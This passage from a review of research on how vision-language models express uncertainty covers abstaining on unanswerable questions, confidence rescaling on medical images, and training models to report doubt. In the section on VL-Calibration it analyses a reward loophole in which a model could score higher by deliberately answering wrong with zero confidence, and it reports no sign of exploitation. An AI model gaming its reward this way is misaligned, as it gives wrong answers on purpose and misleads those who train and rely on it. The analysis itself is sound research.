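2. Use a separate language model to turn each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Twenty descriptions make 190 pairs.
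4. Subtract the average similarity from 1.

With K descriptions and embeddings e₁ to e_K, the score is:

diversity = 1 − (2 / (K(K − 1))) × Σ_{i<j} cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)

A score near 0 means that the model describes the image the same way every time. On the damaged ImageNet photographs, the diversity score rose with the amount of damage for every model, and the pictures that a model declined to label had higher scores than those it labelled. A user can run the test without knowing the correct answers. If the score rises as the images get harder, the "unknown" sentence will probably work on images of that kind.

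The score for galaxy images stayed flat regardless of how much the volunteers disagreed. A model that has too little knowledge to interpret an image in more than one way may write the same general description 20 times, so the test gives an ambiguous galaxy the same low score as a clear one.

The embeddings could also be at fault, since two descriptions of a galaxy that differ only on whether it has arms may get very similar numbers. That can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers also sampled the category labels several times, and each model's labels were no less consistent on ambiguous galaxies. *Visual Semantic Entropy* reports a more general reason, which is that a model's internal encoding of an ambiguous image can be overconfident. This keeps the sampled answers alike and makes the uncertainty look too small.

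Wang and Nalisnick reached the same conclusions about everyday and specialist images in the journal version of their study, *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?* (2026).

### Dark photographs

A model can lack a clear image as well as specialist knowledge. Ferdous's low-light study of July 2026 used photographs of familiar dishes. In the darkest version, where he cut the brightness to 15% and added noise, Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.22, below the 0.25 expected from guessing among the four options, while its confidence barely changed. The accuracy of SmolVLM, another small model, fell from 0.97 to 0.42, while its token probability fell from 0.94 to 0.84.

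Ferdous concludes that neither kind of confidence is reliable in such darkness. Token probability did not clearly beat chance for either model, and SmolVLM's AUROC was only 0.54. Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.68 (margin 0.54 to 0.80). But this result comes from 100 photographs, and the model got 22 of them right.

Temperature scaling made the model's stated confidence less reliable on the darkest photographs, raising the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.650 to 0.756. The scaling had been fitted to clean photographs, where the model stated about 0.9 confidence but was right 99% of the time, so it increased the stated confidence.

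*Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) found a similar pattern with medical images. Removing the right option from multiple-choice questions made accuracy collapse across 12 VLMs but barely changed their uncertainty scores.

Ferdous's models had to choose one of four dishes, so his study can't show whether they would have declined to answer if allowed to. He recommends checking an image's quality before giving it to the model. Brightening the image is less dependable. In *DarkQA* (2025), a test with dark indoor scenes, enhancement software improved accuracy at the two darkest levels but reduced it at the three milder ones.

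### Stronger models and unanswerable questions

Newer and larger models also rarely decline to answer by default. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 2.5-32B-VL in April 2026 on 553 college-level science questions and 1,526 questions about long documents. About 45% of the questions were unanswerable. The researchers made these from ordinary questions by covering or darkening the image, hiding pages of the document, or rewriting the question to ask about something the image did not show.

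With the standard prompt, which did not mention declining to answer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 1.2% of the unanswerable science questions, Qwen 4.0% and GPT-5 4.9%. The researchers then added a much stronger version of Wang and Nalisnick's sentence. They warned the model that any wrong answer could have extremely harmful effects, claimed that the user would go to prison for mistakes, and told it to say "I Don't Know" if unsure. With this addition, GPT-5 declined 37.2% of the unanswerable science questions, but its accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 68.3% to 61.8%.

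They also tried a multi-agent system in which a Reasoner agent proposes an answer and a Verifier agent approves it or replaces it with "I Don't Know". The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Declining an answerable question counts as an error.

| Set-up | Science: unanswerable declined | Science: answerable right | Documents: unanswerable declined | Documents: answerable right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
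| Standard prompt | 1.2% | 60.7% | 17.0% | 67.3% |
| Strong warning | 41.7% | 59.7% | 71.2% | 64.6% |
| Prompt to check the evidence first | 62.8% | 64.3% | 82.8% | 46.4% |
| Reasoner and Verifier, standard prompt | 82.9% | 38.2% | 85.2% | 46.2% |

The Verifier caught most of the unanswerable questions but also rejected many correct answers. GPT-5 lost fewer of them. With a Verifier, it declined 61.7% of the unanswerable science questions and answered 53.6% of the answerable ones correctly. Letting the two agents go back and forth for up to three rounds did not improve the overall trade-off.

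Part of the Verifier's effect probably comes from its prompt, which told it to look for flaws and said that approving a wrong answer is worse than abstaining. A second agent may not be necessary. On the science questions, a single call to Claude, told to list what evidence was present and what was missing, gave a better balance than the Verifier. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning had almost no effect, with 1.6% of questions declined, so the instruction to look for missing evidence made the difference.

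How often Claude declined to answer also depended on why the question was unanswerable. With the strong warning and step-by-step reasoning, it declined 78.5% of the science questions that asked for something the image could not show. It declined 43.3% when the image was dark, blurred or crossed by black bars, and only 26.2% when parts of the image were missing or masked. Madhusudhan and colleagues suggest that the model tries to infer an answer from the parts that are still visible. Claude also performed poorly on documents with contradictory notes.

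This test is harder than recognising noisy pictures of cats, and its results are less favourable to letting a model answer "unknown" when images are damaged. The two studies are hard to compare directly, though, because Wang and Nalisnick's model only had to recognise one of ten everyday things, while a half-covered circuit diagram may still contain enough detail to suggest a plausible calculation.

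### Models that register the problem and answer anyway

*From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) looked inside the models for the uncertainty missing from their answers. Its September 2026 benchmark uses unedited photographs and questions about details that are too small, hidden or outside the frame. Half of the 300 test questions are unanswerable.

When given only the image and the question, eight open models declined 11.4% of the unanswerable questions on average, and three closed models declined 16.3%. The researchers then asked the same models to answer yes or no to whether a viewer could reliably answer the question from the image. The open models identified 78.0% of the unanswerable questions, and the closed models identified 94.9%.

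These averages overstate how well the models distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones, because some models rejected more questions overall. Claude Haiku 4.5 identified 98.7% of the unanswerable questions but also rejected 61.6% of the answerable ones. GPT-5.4-mini did much better, identifying about 90% of each kind correctly. When asked the questions directly, it had declined only 11.9% of the unanswerable ones.

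To see whether this information is also present when a model answers directly, He and Chen recorded its internal state just before the first word of the answer. They averaged these states over answerable training questions and again over unanswerable ones, and scored each new question x by its position on the line between the two averages:

z(x) = (h(x) − c) · d / σ

Here h(x) is the internal state, c is the midpoint between the two averages, d is the direction from the unanswerable average to the answerable one, and σ puts the scores on a common scale. When Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered directly, the score separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.90, even though d came from runs with the yes-or-no question. Yet the model declined only 13.3% of the unanswerable test questions. He and Chen suspect that training rewards answers so heavily that the signal does not affect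 what the model writes.

Their remedy, Rep2Act, trains the model to start with a single letter that marks the question as answerable or unanswerable, then write its reasoning, then give an answer or a refusal that matches the letter. A small classifier that reads the model's internal states helps choose the letter. The share of questions on which Qwen2.5-VL-3B correctly chose whether to answer or decline rose from 56.7% to 86.3%, and the share for the 7-billion-parameter version rose from 59.3% to 88.7%. Accuracy on three standard tests of image understanding changed by less than a percentage point. Fine-tuning the smaller model without the letter reached at most 77.7% across the four formats they tried.

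The gains were much smaller on other benchmarks. The smaller model's share of right choices rose from 53.3% to 56.8% on TUBench, which includes geometry problems and tables, and from 50.6% to 55.4% on UNK-VQA, which uses edited photographs and questions. The trained model's answerability score had an AUROC of 0.93 on He and Chen's own test but 0.57 to 0.58 on these two. The signal they found inside the model may therefore partly reflect the kinds of detail missing from their photographs, rather than whether a question can be answered in general.

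### Is a prompt enough?

Wang and Nalisnick conclude that a prompt is enough for everyday images, while Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that models need training to decline well. Both may be right about the images they used. Wang and Nalisnick tested prompting on ten familiar categories, with damage that was easy to notice. Madhusudhan and colleagues used hard questions with the evidence partly removed, but they did not train a model. They argue for training because none of their prompts worked well enough. However, prompting the model to check the evidence first did improve results, which suggests that other prompts could work better still.

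He and Chen trained models, and *CertainlyUncertain* had already reported in 2025 that fine-tuning on pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions helps VLMs in uncertain cases. But the advantage of training over a prompt looks modest in He and Chen's results. Without training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B made the right choice 83.4% of the time when given the yes-or-no question, compared with 88.7% after training. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the figures were 74.7% and 86.3%. A developer could ask that question before every answer, though this would require a second call to the model. Training seems most useful for small models that have to decline to answer without being prompted, on images like those they trained on.

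In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) tested a method between the two, which alters a model's internal states while it reads the prompt but leaves its weights unchanged. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates those states into many features, to find features that are more active when the model correctly declines and others that are more active when it correctly answers. They then strengthened the first group and weakened the second. In tests on LLaVA-1.6, an older open model, this balanced answering and declining better than declining whenever a confidence score was low. It worked best when the question did not fit the image or the options did not fit the question. It was less effective when the right answer was missing from an otherwise sensible list, which suggests that a model has no single internal mechanism for answering "unknown".

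None of these studies trained a model to answer "unknown" on galaxies or heart traces, where Wang and Nalisnick's prompt failed. Training could easily make a model answer "unknown" for more galaxies, but to do so for the right ones, the model would also have to learn enough astronomy to tell an ambiguous galaxy from a clear one.

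## Rescaling confidence after the fact, with medical images as the test

A developer can also correct a model's confidence without changing its answers. The developer collects some answers, marks each one right or wrong, and fits a formula that turns the model's confidence scores into numbers closer to its actual accuracy. The formula then adjusts the score of every later answer. This takes very few resources and works on closed models, but it relies on later images resembling the ones used for fitting.

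### Temperature and Platt scaling

A model that chooses among several options gives each option k a raw score zₖ, called a logit. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number T before turning the logits into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature above 1 evens the probabilities out, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. The top option stays the same, so accuracy does too. If there are only two options, or if a single confidence score c stands for "right" against "wrong", the formula becomes:

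c′ = σ(ln(c / (1 − c)) / T), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

For a confidence of 0.95, the logarithm is 2.94. Dividing it by a temperature of 4 gives 0.74, and σ turns that into about 0.68. The same temperature turns 0.60 into 0.53. In this two-way form, no temperature can move a score from above 0.5 to below it, which is a problem if a model states 0.9 and is right 30% of the time. Platt scaling solves this by adding a shift:

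c′ = σ(a × c + b)

Some versions use ln(c / (1 − c)) in place of c. The developer chooses the values of a and b that make the right and wrong marks in the labelled set most probable under the formula.

When its slope a is positive, Platt scaling applies the same increasing function to every score. This preserves the order of the scores, including ties, so AUROC cannot change even if ECE falls almost to zero. The benefit is that a score at a threshold of 0.8 now corresponds to roughly an 80% chance of being correct.

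Temperature scaling with more than two options is a partial exception, because the new score also depends on how the remaining probability is spread across the other options. At a temperature of 0.5, a top probability of 0.60 with one other option at 0.40 becomes 0.69, while a top probability of 0.55 with nine others at 0.05 each becomes 0.93. The second answer now ranks above the first, so AUROC can rise or fall.

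### Eight models on medical questions

*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested rescaling on 2,012 questions about 799 medical images, such as X-rays and MRI scans. The questions came from three existing sets, VQA-RAD, SLAKE and VQA-Med-2019. A third were yes-or-no, and the rest were open-ended. The researchers used eight general-purpose open models and measured confidence mainly by agreement, the share of 20 attempts at a question that gave the most common answer.

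| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap in points | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 56.2% | 86.0% | 29.8 | 0.658 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.5% | 94.3% | 33.8 | 0.612 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.1% | 95.4% | 30.4 | 0.601 |
| InternVL3-2B | 55.4% | 77.4% | 22.0 | 0.752 |
| InternVL3-8B | 61.8% | 81.1% | 19.2 | 0.730 |
| InternVL3-38B | 54.9% | 76.7% | 21.8 | 0.714 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 43.4% | 64.0% | 20.6 | 0.670 |
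| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 47.2% | 75.1% | 27.9 | 0.632 |

Every model was overconfident, and larger models were not reliably better calibrated. Larger models also had lower AUROC in all three families, so agreement among their repeated answers was less useful for telling which answers were right. Qwen3-VL-32B was the most extreme case. On SLAKE's yes-or-no questions, its average confidence was 100%, meaning it gave the same answer in practically all 20 attempts at every question, but it was right only 80.3% of the time and its AUROC was 0.500. Rescaling could lower all those confidence scores to about 80%, but it could not identify which answers were wrong.

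The scoring may exaggerate the gaps a little. A small Qwen model judged the open answers, and in a sample of 125 it accepted only 58 of the 77 that a human expert accepted. But the sample included every answer on which three AI judges had disagreed, so its error rate over all answers was probably lower.

Changing the prompt did not reliably help. Byun and colleagues also tested six prompts that asked for a stated confidence. With the simplest one, ECE on open questions averaged 0.419 across the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Asking for three candidate answers with probabilities only lowered it to 0.356. A prompt that threatened punishment for confident mistakes slightly raised Qwen3-VL-8B's ECE, from 0.363 to 0.381.

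When the models reasoned step by step before each of the repeated answers to open questions, ECE fell from 0.351 to 0.223 for Qwen3-VL-32B but rose from 0.259 to 0.367 for LLaVA-NeXT-7B.

Platt scaling worked much better than any of the prompts. The questions were divided into five parts, and the answers used for fitting were kept separate from those used for testing. Platt scaling lowered the average ECE of stated confidence from 0.419 to 0.042 on open questions and from 0.243 to 0.038 on yes-or-no questions. Isotonic regression, which fits a more flexible step function that never decreases instead of a smooth curve set by two numbers, did only slightly better, at 0.035 and 0.029.

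These results cover only familiar material, since the fitting and test questions came from the same three datasets. SLAKE has 1,061 questions about only 96 images, so unless the researchers split the questions by image, many test images also appeared in the fitting data.

### Adding a hallucination score

To change the order of the answers, a formula needs information that the confidence score does not contain. Byun and colleagues used a hallucination score called VASE, which estimates whether an answer depends on the image. The model answers ten times from the original image and ten times from a slightly altered copy. VASE groups the answers by meaning and compares the two sets, and a higher score indicates that the answer is more likely to be a hallucination. The researchers then added this score, h, to Platt scaling:

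c′ = σ(a × c + b × h + d)

An invented example shows how this can raise AUROC. A wrong answer has a confidence of 0.95 and a hallucination score of 0.9, while a right answer has 0.85 and 0.1. Platt scaling on confidence alone always ranks the wrong answer higher. With the hallucination score included and a = 4, b = −3 and d = −1, the wrong answer gets 0.52 and the right one 0.89.

The table shows the adaptive calibration error (ACE) of stated confidence on open questions. ACE is a version of ECE in which every group contains the same number of answers.

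| Model | ACE before | ACE, Platt | ACE, Platt with hallucination score | AUROC before | AUROC, Platt | AUROC, Platt with hallucination score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.363 | 0.095 | 0.075 | 0.710 | 0.710 | 0.771 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.352 | 0.102 | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.614 | 0.742 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 0.539 | 0.104 | 0.083 | 0.603 | 0.603 | 0.703 |

The hallucination score raised AUROC by an average of 5.3 points across all eight models, both kinds of confidence and both kinds of question. The gain was 10.1 points for stated confidence on open questions. Results were inconsistent on yes-or-no questions, probably because VASE was only weakly related to correctness on them. Replacing VASE with the difference between the logits for "yes" and "no" raised Qwen3-VL-8B's AUROC on those questions by a further 0.150.

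The hallucination score requires 20 extra answers per question, and a developer could use that computation to measure agreement among repeated answers instead. For two of the three models in the table, agreement alone did about as well as stated confidence with the hallucination score. InternVL3-8B had an AUROC of 0.764 with agreement, against 0.742 with the hallucination score, and LLaVA-NeXT-7B had 0.706 against 0.703. For these models, much of the gain may come from asking the question repeatedly rather than from altering the image.

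Qwen3-VL-8B is different, because agreement alone gave it only 0.643. Adding the hallucination score raised that to 0.750. Letting the model reason before each repeated answer gave 0.766 without any hallucination score, but ten such attempts took about 1,445 tokens per question, compared with about 234 for ten plain attempts plus the VASE answers.

### Prompts and other signals

Byun and colleagues found that prompts were weak compared with rescaling, but Xuan and colleagues had reported a more hopeful result in May 2025. Xuan's team compared models tuned to follow instructions, models trained to reason in text, and two OpenAI models trained to reason with images, o3 and o4-mini. Reasoning in text helped a little. On the college-level questions of MMMU-Pro, GPT-4.1 had an ECE of 0.321, while OpenAI's text-reasoning model o1 had 0.245. The ECE of the small Kimi-VL model was 0.492 for the instruction-tuned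 version and 0.433 for the reasoning version.

The two image-reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, had a lower ECE than all the others on every main test, but o4-mini was still poorly calibrated on some. On questions about facts shown in pictures, o4-mini's ECE was 0.069, compared with 0.275 for GPT-4.1. On MathVista, a set of maths problems with diagrams, o4-mini's was 0.388 and GPT-4.1's was 0.485. Only o3 stayed below 0.25 on every main test. OpenAI has not published how it trained o3 and o4-mini, so the study can't show that image reasoning caused the improvement.

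For models without that training, Xuan and colleagues proposed a two-stage prompt. The model first describes the image and states its confidence in the description. It then answers the question and states a second confidence that takes the first into account. They tested this on IsoBench, which covers maths, games, science and algorithms. For Qwen2.5-VL 72B, ECE fell from 0.431 to 0.365 and accuracy rose from 53.7% to 57.0%. For the 7-billion-parameter version, ECE fell from 0.467 to 0.424 and accuracy rose from 47.7% to 49.2%.

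About half of the larger model's improvement in ECE came from more accurate answers. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence fell from about 96.8% to 93.5%. An ECE of 0.365 is still poor, but the prompt, unlike rescaling, corrected some answers and needed no labelled data. The comparison did not include AUROC.

The choice of starting confidence signal also matters. Ding, Ni and Bi (2025), in *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?*, compared token probability, agreement among repeated answers and stated confidence on three open models and three sets of questions. They reduced each signal to "confident" or "not confident" and counted a match when the model was confident and right, or not confident and wrong. Stated confidence usually matched least often. For LLaVA-1.5 on MMMU-Pro, it matched 25.1% of the time, compared with 68.0% for token probability and 67.1% for agreement.

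That comparison favours the other two signals, because the researchers chose their cut-off points using labelled data but used the stated "certain" or "uncertain" unchanged. Another of their methods allows a fairer comparison, because it asks the model for a probability between 0 and 1 and fits a cut-off to that too. For LLaVA-1.5 on MMMU-Pro, this raised the match to 60.9%. Token probability still did better in all nine combinations of model and question set, though by only one to three points in four of them.

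A model that is usually wrong can score well on this measure by always saying "not confident". On Dyn-VQA, a set of hard questions that need outside knowledge, LLaVA-1.5 answered only 8.8% correctly with the basic prompt, so always saying "not confident" would score about 91%. For every model on that set, all three basic signals scored lower than this constant answer would have. When the researchers told LLaVA-1.5 that its answers seemed wrong, it rejected all of them and still scored 90.0%.

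Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instinct vs. Reflection*, combined token probability and stated confidence instead of choosing between them. Their method, published in April 2026, works on multiple-choice questions and uses five signals φⱼ: token probability, stated confidence, how closely those two agree, the lead of the top option over the second, and how concentrated the probabilities are. The formula extends Platt scaling:

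c′ = σ(b + Σⱼ wⱼ × φⱼ), with no weight wⱼ below zero

A stronger signal therefore never lowers the result. The first three signals are converted to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), so with token probability alone the formula is ordinary Platt scaling. A final step adjusts b until average confidence equals accuracy. This requires knowing the accuracy, so for a new kind of image someone would first have to label some answers.

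The method usually lowered ECE, but it did not reliably improve AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. For InternVL3.5-8B on MMMU-Pro, ECE fell from 0.419 with stated confidence to 0.024 with the method, but AUROC also fell, from 0.704 to 0.605. Token probability was close to chance there, with an AUROC of 0.503, and four of the method's five signals depend on it, which may explain the drop in AUROC. For the same model on MMStar, a general test of image understanding, the method did better than the better single signal on both measures, lowering ECE from 0.201 to 0.071 and raising AUROC from 0.704 to 0.729.

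Combining several signals can therefore improve or worsen the ranking of answers by confidence, whereas Platt scaling with a positive slope doesn't change it. A developer who mainly wants confidence percentages that match actual accuracy has little reason to use more than Platt scaling. Adding a signal makes sense for finding wrong answers, but only after checking that it raises AUROC on the images in question.

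### When the images change

A rescaling formula uses only the confidence scores it receives. Suppose a model's confidence is 0.95 on familiar images and it is right 68% of the time. A temperature of 4 corrects this almost exactly. If the model's confidence is also 0.95 on images of rare species but it is right 30% of the time, the formula still gives 0.68, which is 38 points too high. This is smaller than the original 65-point error, but a user who trusts the corrected number would expect about twice as many right answers as the model gives.

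In Byun and colleagues' results, InternVL3-38B's average confidence was 83.3% on SLAKE, where it was right 67.1% of the time, and 64.7% on VQA-Med, where it was right 23.0% of the time. Lowering its confidence by the 16 points needed on SLAKE would leave it about 25 points too high on VQA-Med. InternVL3-8B would not have this problem, because it was overconfident by about 19 points on both datasets.

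The researchers also fitted the formula that includes the hallucination score on each of the three sets and tested it on the other two. They report that the choice of fitting set made relatively little difference. This is encouraging, but all three sets contain medical images with similar kinds of questions. The hallucination score may also help by rising when the images get harder, a change that plain Platt scaling cannot take into account.

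The same problem can need a different correction depending on how it is presented. On maths problems from IsoBench, Xuan and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL 72B had an ECE of 0.353 with pictures and 0.008 with the same content as text. A correction that fixed the model's confidence on the pictures would worsen its calibration on the text.

In these examples, rescaling at least moves confidence in the right direction, because the model is overconfident on familiar images too. If a model is underconfident on familiar images, rescaling raises its confidence, which can worsen its calibration on other images. This happened in Ferdous's low-light test, where a temperature fitted to clean food photographs increased the calibration error on dark ones.

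Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, report the same problem with CLIP, which normally classifies a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a cat". Prompt tuning replaces the fixed words with numbers learned from a few labelled pictures, here 16 per class. The researchers tuned CLIP on some classes in each of 11 image collections, then tested it on those classes and new ones. CLIP became underconfident on the familiar classes and overconfident on the new ones.

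A single temperature cannot correct both underconfidence and overconfidence, because the first requires a temperature below 1 and the second requires one above 1. For example, a temperature of 0.5 raises a two-way score of 0.80 to 0.94, which improves calibration if the model is right 94% of the time but worsens it if the model is right 60% of the time. The table gives the average ECE for three ways of tuning the prompt.

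| Tuning method | Familiar classes, before | Familiar classes, temperature scaling | New classes, before | New classes, temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 6.35% | 2.96% | 12.45% | 9.45% |
| MaPLe | 3.19% | 2.89% | 5.76% | 7.28% |
| KgCoOp | 6.02% | 8.79% | 3.71% | 5.18% |

As expected, MaPLe's calibration improved slightly on familiar classes and worsened on new ones. The decline was large for aircraft models, where ECE on new classes rose from 11.24% to 19.11%. CoOp improved on both, though its calibration error on new classes was still more than three times that on familiar ones, and KgCoOp got worse on both. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of temperature scaling. Scaling cannot change accuracy, yet CoOp's accuracy on familiar classes differs between the two rows of results (81.0% and 83.1%), so the researchers must have compared separate training runs.

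Sharifdeen and colleagues' remedy changes the training, but they also tested DAC, an earlier method that adjusts the temperature for each new class according to how much its name differs in meaning from the familiar ones. DAC lowered MaPLe's ECE on new classes to 4.61%, whereas a single temperature raised it. DAC works because the user gives CLIP a list of class names, which shows which ones are new, but a chatbot that receives a photograph of an unknown plant has no such list.

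Two other studies tested rescaling on altered images, although neither used models that answer in text. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) applied several methods to image classifiers. The methods worked well on ordinary images and under the two mildest levels of damage, but helped much less as the damage increased. When the damage was severe, rescaling could leave a classifier worse calibrated than no correction. More flexible methods, such as isotonic regression, also lost most of their advantage over temperature scaling.

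*Beyond Accuracy* (August 2026) found much the same in models for satellite images. Temperature scaling fitted to clear images improved calibration on those images but not on cloudy ones. At the third level of cloud, average ECE rose from 0.400 to 0.403 for models trained on satellite data and from 0.241 to 0.251 for general-purpose models. Averaging the predictions of several models helped somewhat but required several times as much computation.

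One possible remedy is to fit the formula on a wider range of images. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) describes a 2023 method by Zou and colleagues that uses both ordinary and difficult images. The same paper notes that most work of this kind concerns images that look different but still contain the answer. If darkness or a missing video frame has removed the evidence, a formula fitted to complete images cannot detect the loss from the score alone.

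A developer who can label new images can also refit the formula. Byun and colleagues found that 10 to 25 labelled examples gave most of the benefit of their method, and that 100 to 200 gave nearly all of it. Labelling that many is a small burden for a hospital that buys a new scanner, for example, but someone has to notice that the images have changed, and confidence scores may not reveal it. In the satellite study, confidence scores did not flag the errors, but changes in the models' internal representations of the images tracked the loss of calibration. The study does not establish whether those internal changes could be used to correct the scores.

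## Training a model to report doubt about what it sees

Training can change how a model produces its confidence score, whereas rescaling only adjusts the score afterward. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to train VLMs to state lower confidence when an image contains less useful information.

### Adding noise to the object in question

In *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to state lower confidence when more noise covered the object a question was about. They took pictures with questions and answers from an existing collection. A small language model picked out the object each question was about, such as a steak on a plate, and two image tools located it and traced its outline. The researchers then chose a confidence label between 0% and 100% and added noise only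 inside the outline, with more noise for lower labels. A label of 100% meant a clean object, and a label of 30% meant 70% of the maximum number of noise steps.

The researchers first trained the model to reply with the label when given the noisy picture, the question and the answer. They then trained it to prefer the label to its opposite, such as "30%" over "70%" for a picture labelled 30%. The prompt attributed the answer to another model because the researchers had found that models gave inflated ratings when asked about their own answers.

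Four models from 2023 and 2024 were tested on POPE, a set of questions about whether a particular object is in a picture. In the random version, the absent objects are chosen at random, while in the adversarial version they are objects that often appear with those in the picture. The table shows expected calibration error (ECE) before and after training.

| Model | Random, before | Random, after | Adversarial, before | Adversarial, after |
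|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 0.570 | 0.423 | 0.548 | 0.441 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.412 | 0.405 | 0.477 | 0.395 |
| InternVL2 | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.185 | 0.129 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 0.180 | 0.095 | 0.379 | 0.240 |

Every figure improved, but both Qwen models were still about 40 points off. On another test, AMBER, Qwen-VL's Brier score for questions about the attributes of objects fell from 0.473 to 0.278, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always stating 50%.

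Training did more to improve the order of the ratings. Qwen2-VL gave the correct answer the highest confidence on only 11% of the random questions before training and on 71% afterwards. The first figure was probably low because the model often rated both answers the same. Training did not generally make the answers less accurate, and accuracy on AMBER's attribute questions rose from 78.2% to 80.9%.

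The position of the noise mattered. Qwen2-VL's calibration did not improve when Zhao and colleagues spread the noise over the whole picture instead. The same two training stages on clean pictures did not improve calibration either.

This method bases its labels on the amount of noise, regardless of whether the model can name the object. A sharp photograph of a chestnut shortwing would get a label of 100% even if the model had never learned the name. The method therefore teaches a model to doubt degraded pictures, but not clear pictures of rare things. The scale is also arbitrary, since a steak under half the maximum noise may still be easy to recognise.

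Later work added a reward for being right. In *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on pairs of clean and noisy images. The reward was higher if the model's token probabilities showed less confidence on the noisy copy, and if its confidence on the clean image was high for right answers and low for wrong ones. Training made the model's confidence much more sensitive to noise on Math-Vision, a set of competition maths problems with pictures. Noise lowered confidence by 0.32 on the study's logarithmic scale before training and by 1.39 afterwards.

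Calibration hardly changed, though. ECE on the clean images fell from 0.646 to 0.622, while accuracy rose from 23.0% to 26.4%. If the model was overconfident throughout, the rise in accuracy explains the whole drop in ECE, and average confidence did not fall. A model can learn to be less confident about a noisy image than a clean one and still be far too confident about both.

### Two scores and one reward

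*VL-Calibration*, released in April 2026, trains a model to give separate confidence scores for what it saw and for how it reasoned. A wrong answer to a geometry problem may come from misreading the diagram or from a slip in the algebra, and a single score cannot show which. The model first describes the image, then reasons to an answer, then rates each part from 0 to 10. The method converts the ratings to numbers between 0 and 1 and combines them with the harmonic mean:

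c = 2 × c_vis × c_reas / (c_vis + c_reas)

If visual confidence is 0.3 and reasoning confidence is 0.9, their harmonic mean is 0.54 / 1.2 = 0.45, while an ordinary average would be 0.60. The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower score, which makes sense because sound reasoning from a misread diagram usually gives a wrong answer. In a comparison of four ways to combine the scores, the harmonic mean gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.098 and the ordinary average 0.145.

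The training is a form of reinforcement learning. The model answers each question eight times, and the training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. Leaving out constant details, the reward for one answer is:

reward = y − 2 × (c − y)² − 0.4 × (c_vis − s)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s is an estimate of how well the model saw the image. The middle term is twice the Brier score. A wrong answer loses 1.62 on that term at a confidence of 0.9, and 0.405 at 0.45. On average, the model loses least when its confidence equals its real chance of being right.

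The doubling can make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than a real attempt. Suppose the model has a 40% chance of getting a question right. If it tries and states a confidence of 0.4, the first two terms average 0.4 − 2 × 0.24 = −0.08. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer with zero confidence, they come to 0. Accuracy rose under VL-Calibration, even on its hardest benchmarks, so there is no sign that the model exploited this loophole on a large scale. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Before Answering*, guard against such loopholes in text-only models by rewarding the confidence and the answer separately.

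Such training has a more practical limit. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that the model learns only from the confidence scores it happens to produce. If a model gives a score of 9 or 10 nearly every time, the training has few chances to reward low scores.

### A stand-in for knowing whether the model saw correctly

The training problems come with correct answers, but no labels showing whether the model's descriptions of the images are right. Using a stronger model to judge the descriptions would have cost about $43,200 per training run. VL-Calibration instead estimates s from two measurements of the model being trained.

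The first is how much the description depends on the image. The method hides a random 80% of the image patches, runs the same description through the model again, and uses KL divergence to measure how much the probabilities of the description's tokens change. A small change suggests that the model could have written the description without the image.

The second is how sharp the token probabilities are with the full image. If the model puts nearly all the probability on one token at each step, the entropy is low. If it wavers between "three" and "four", the entropy is higher. With D for the average KL divergence and H for the average entropy, the raw score is:

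raw score = ln(D) − ln(H)

A description with D = 0.8 and H = 0.2 scores 1.39, and one with D = 0.2 and H = 0.8 scores −1.39. The method then compares each score with the others in the same training batch and converts it to a number, s, between 0 and 1. An average description gets 0.5 however accurate the batch is, so s shows how a description compares with the rest of its batch, not how likely it is to be correct.

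To check the estimate, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to judge 1,500 descriptions. The raw score separated correct descriptions from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.746, which was better than the other measures they tried but much less reliable than a real label.

The estimate can miss confident errors about unfamiliar objects. It gives a low score when a model's description doesn't depend on the image or when its token probabilities are spread out. But if a model uses a rare bird's plumage to name the wrong species, and gives that name a high probability, neither applies and the description gets a high score.

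VL-Calibration also adjusts the training token by token. When an answer does worse than average, the method raises the penalty by up to 10% for the tokens in the description that depended least on the image or were least certain, and lowers it by up to 10% for the best-supported ones.

### What the training achieved

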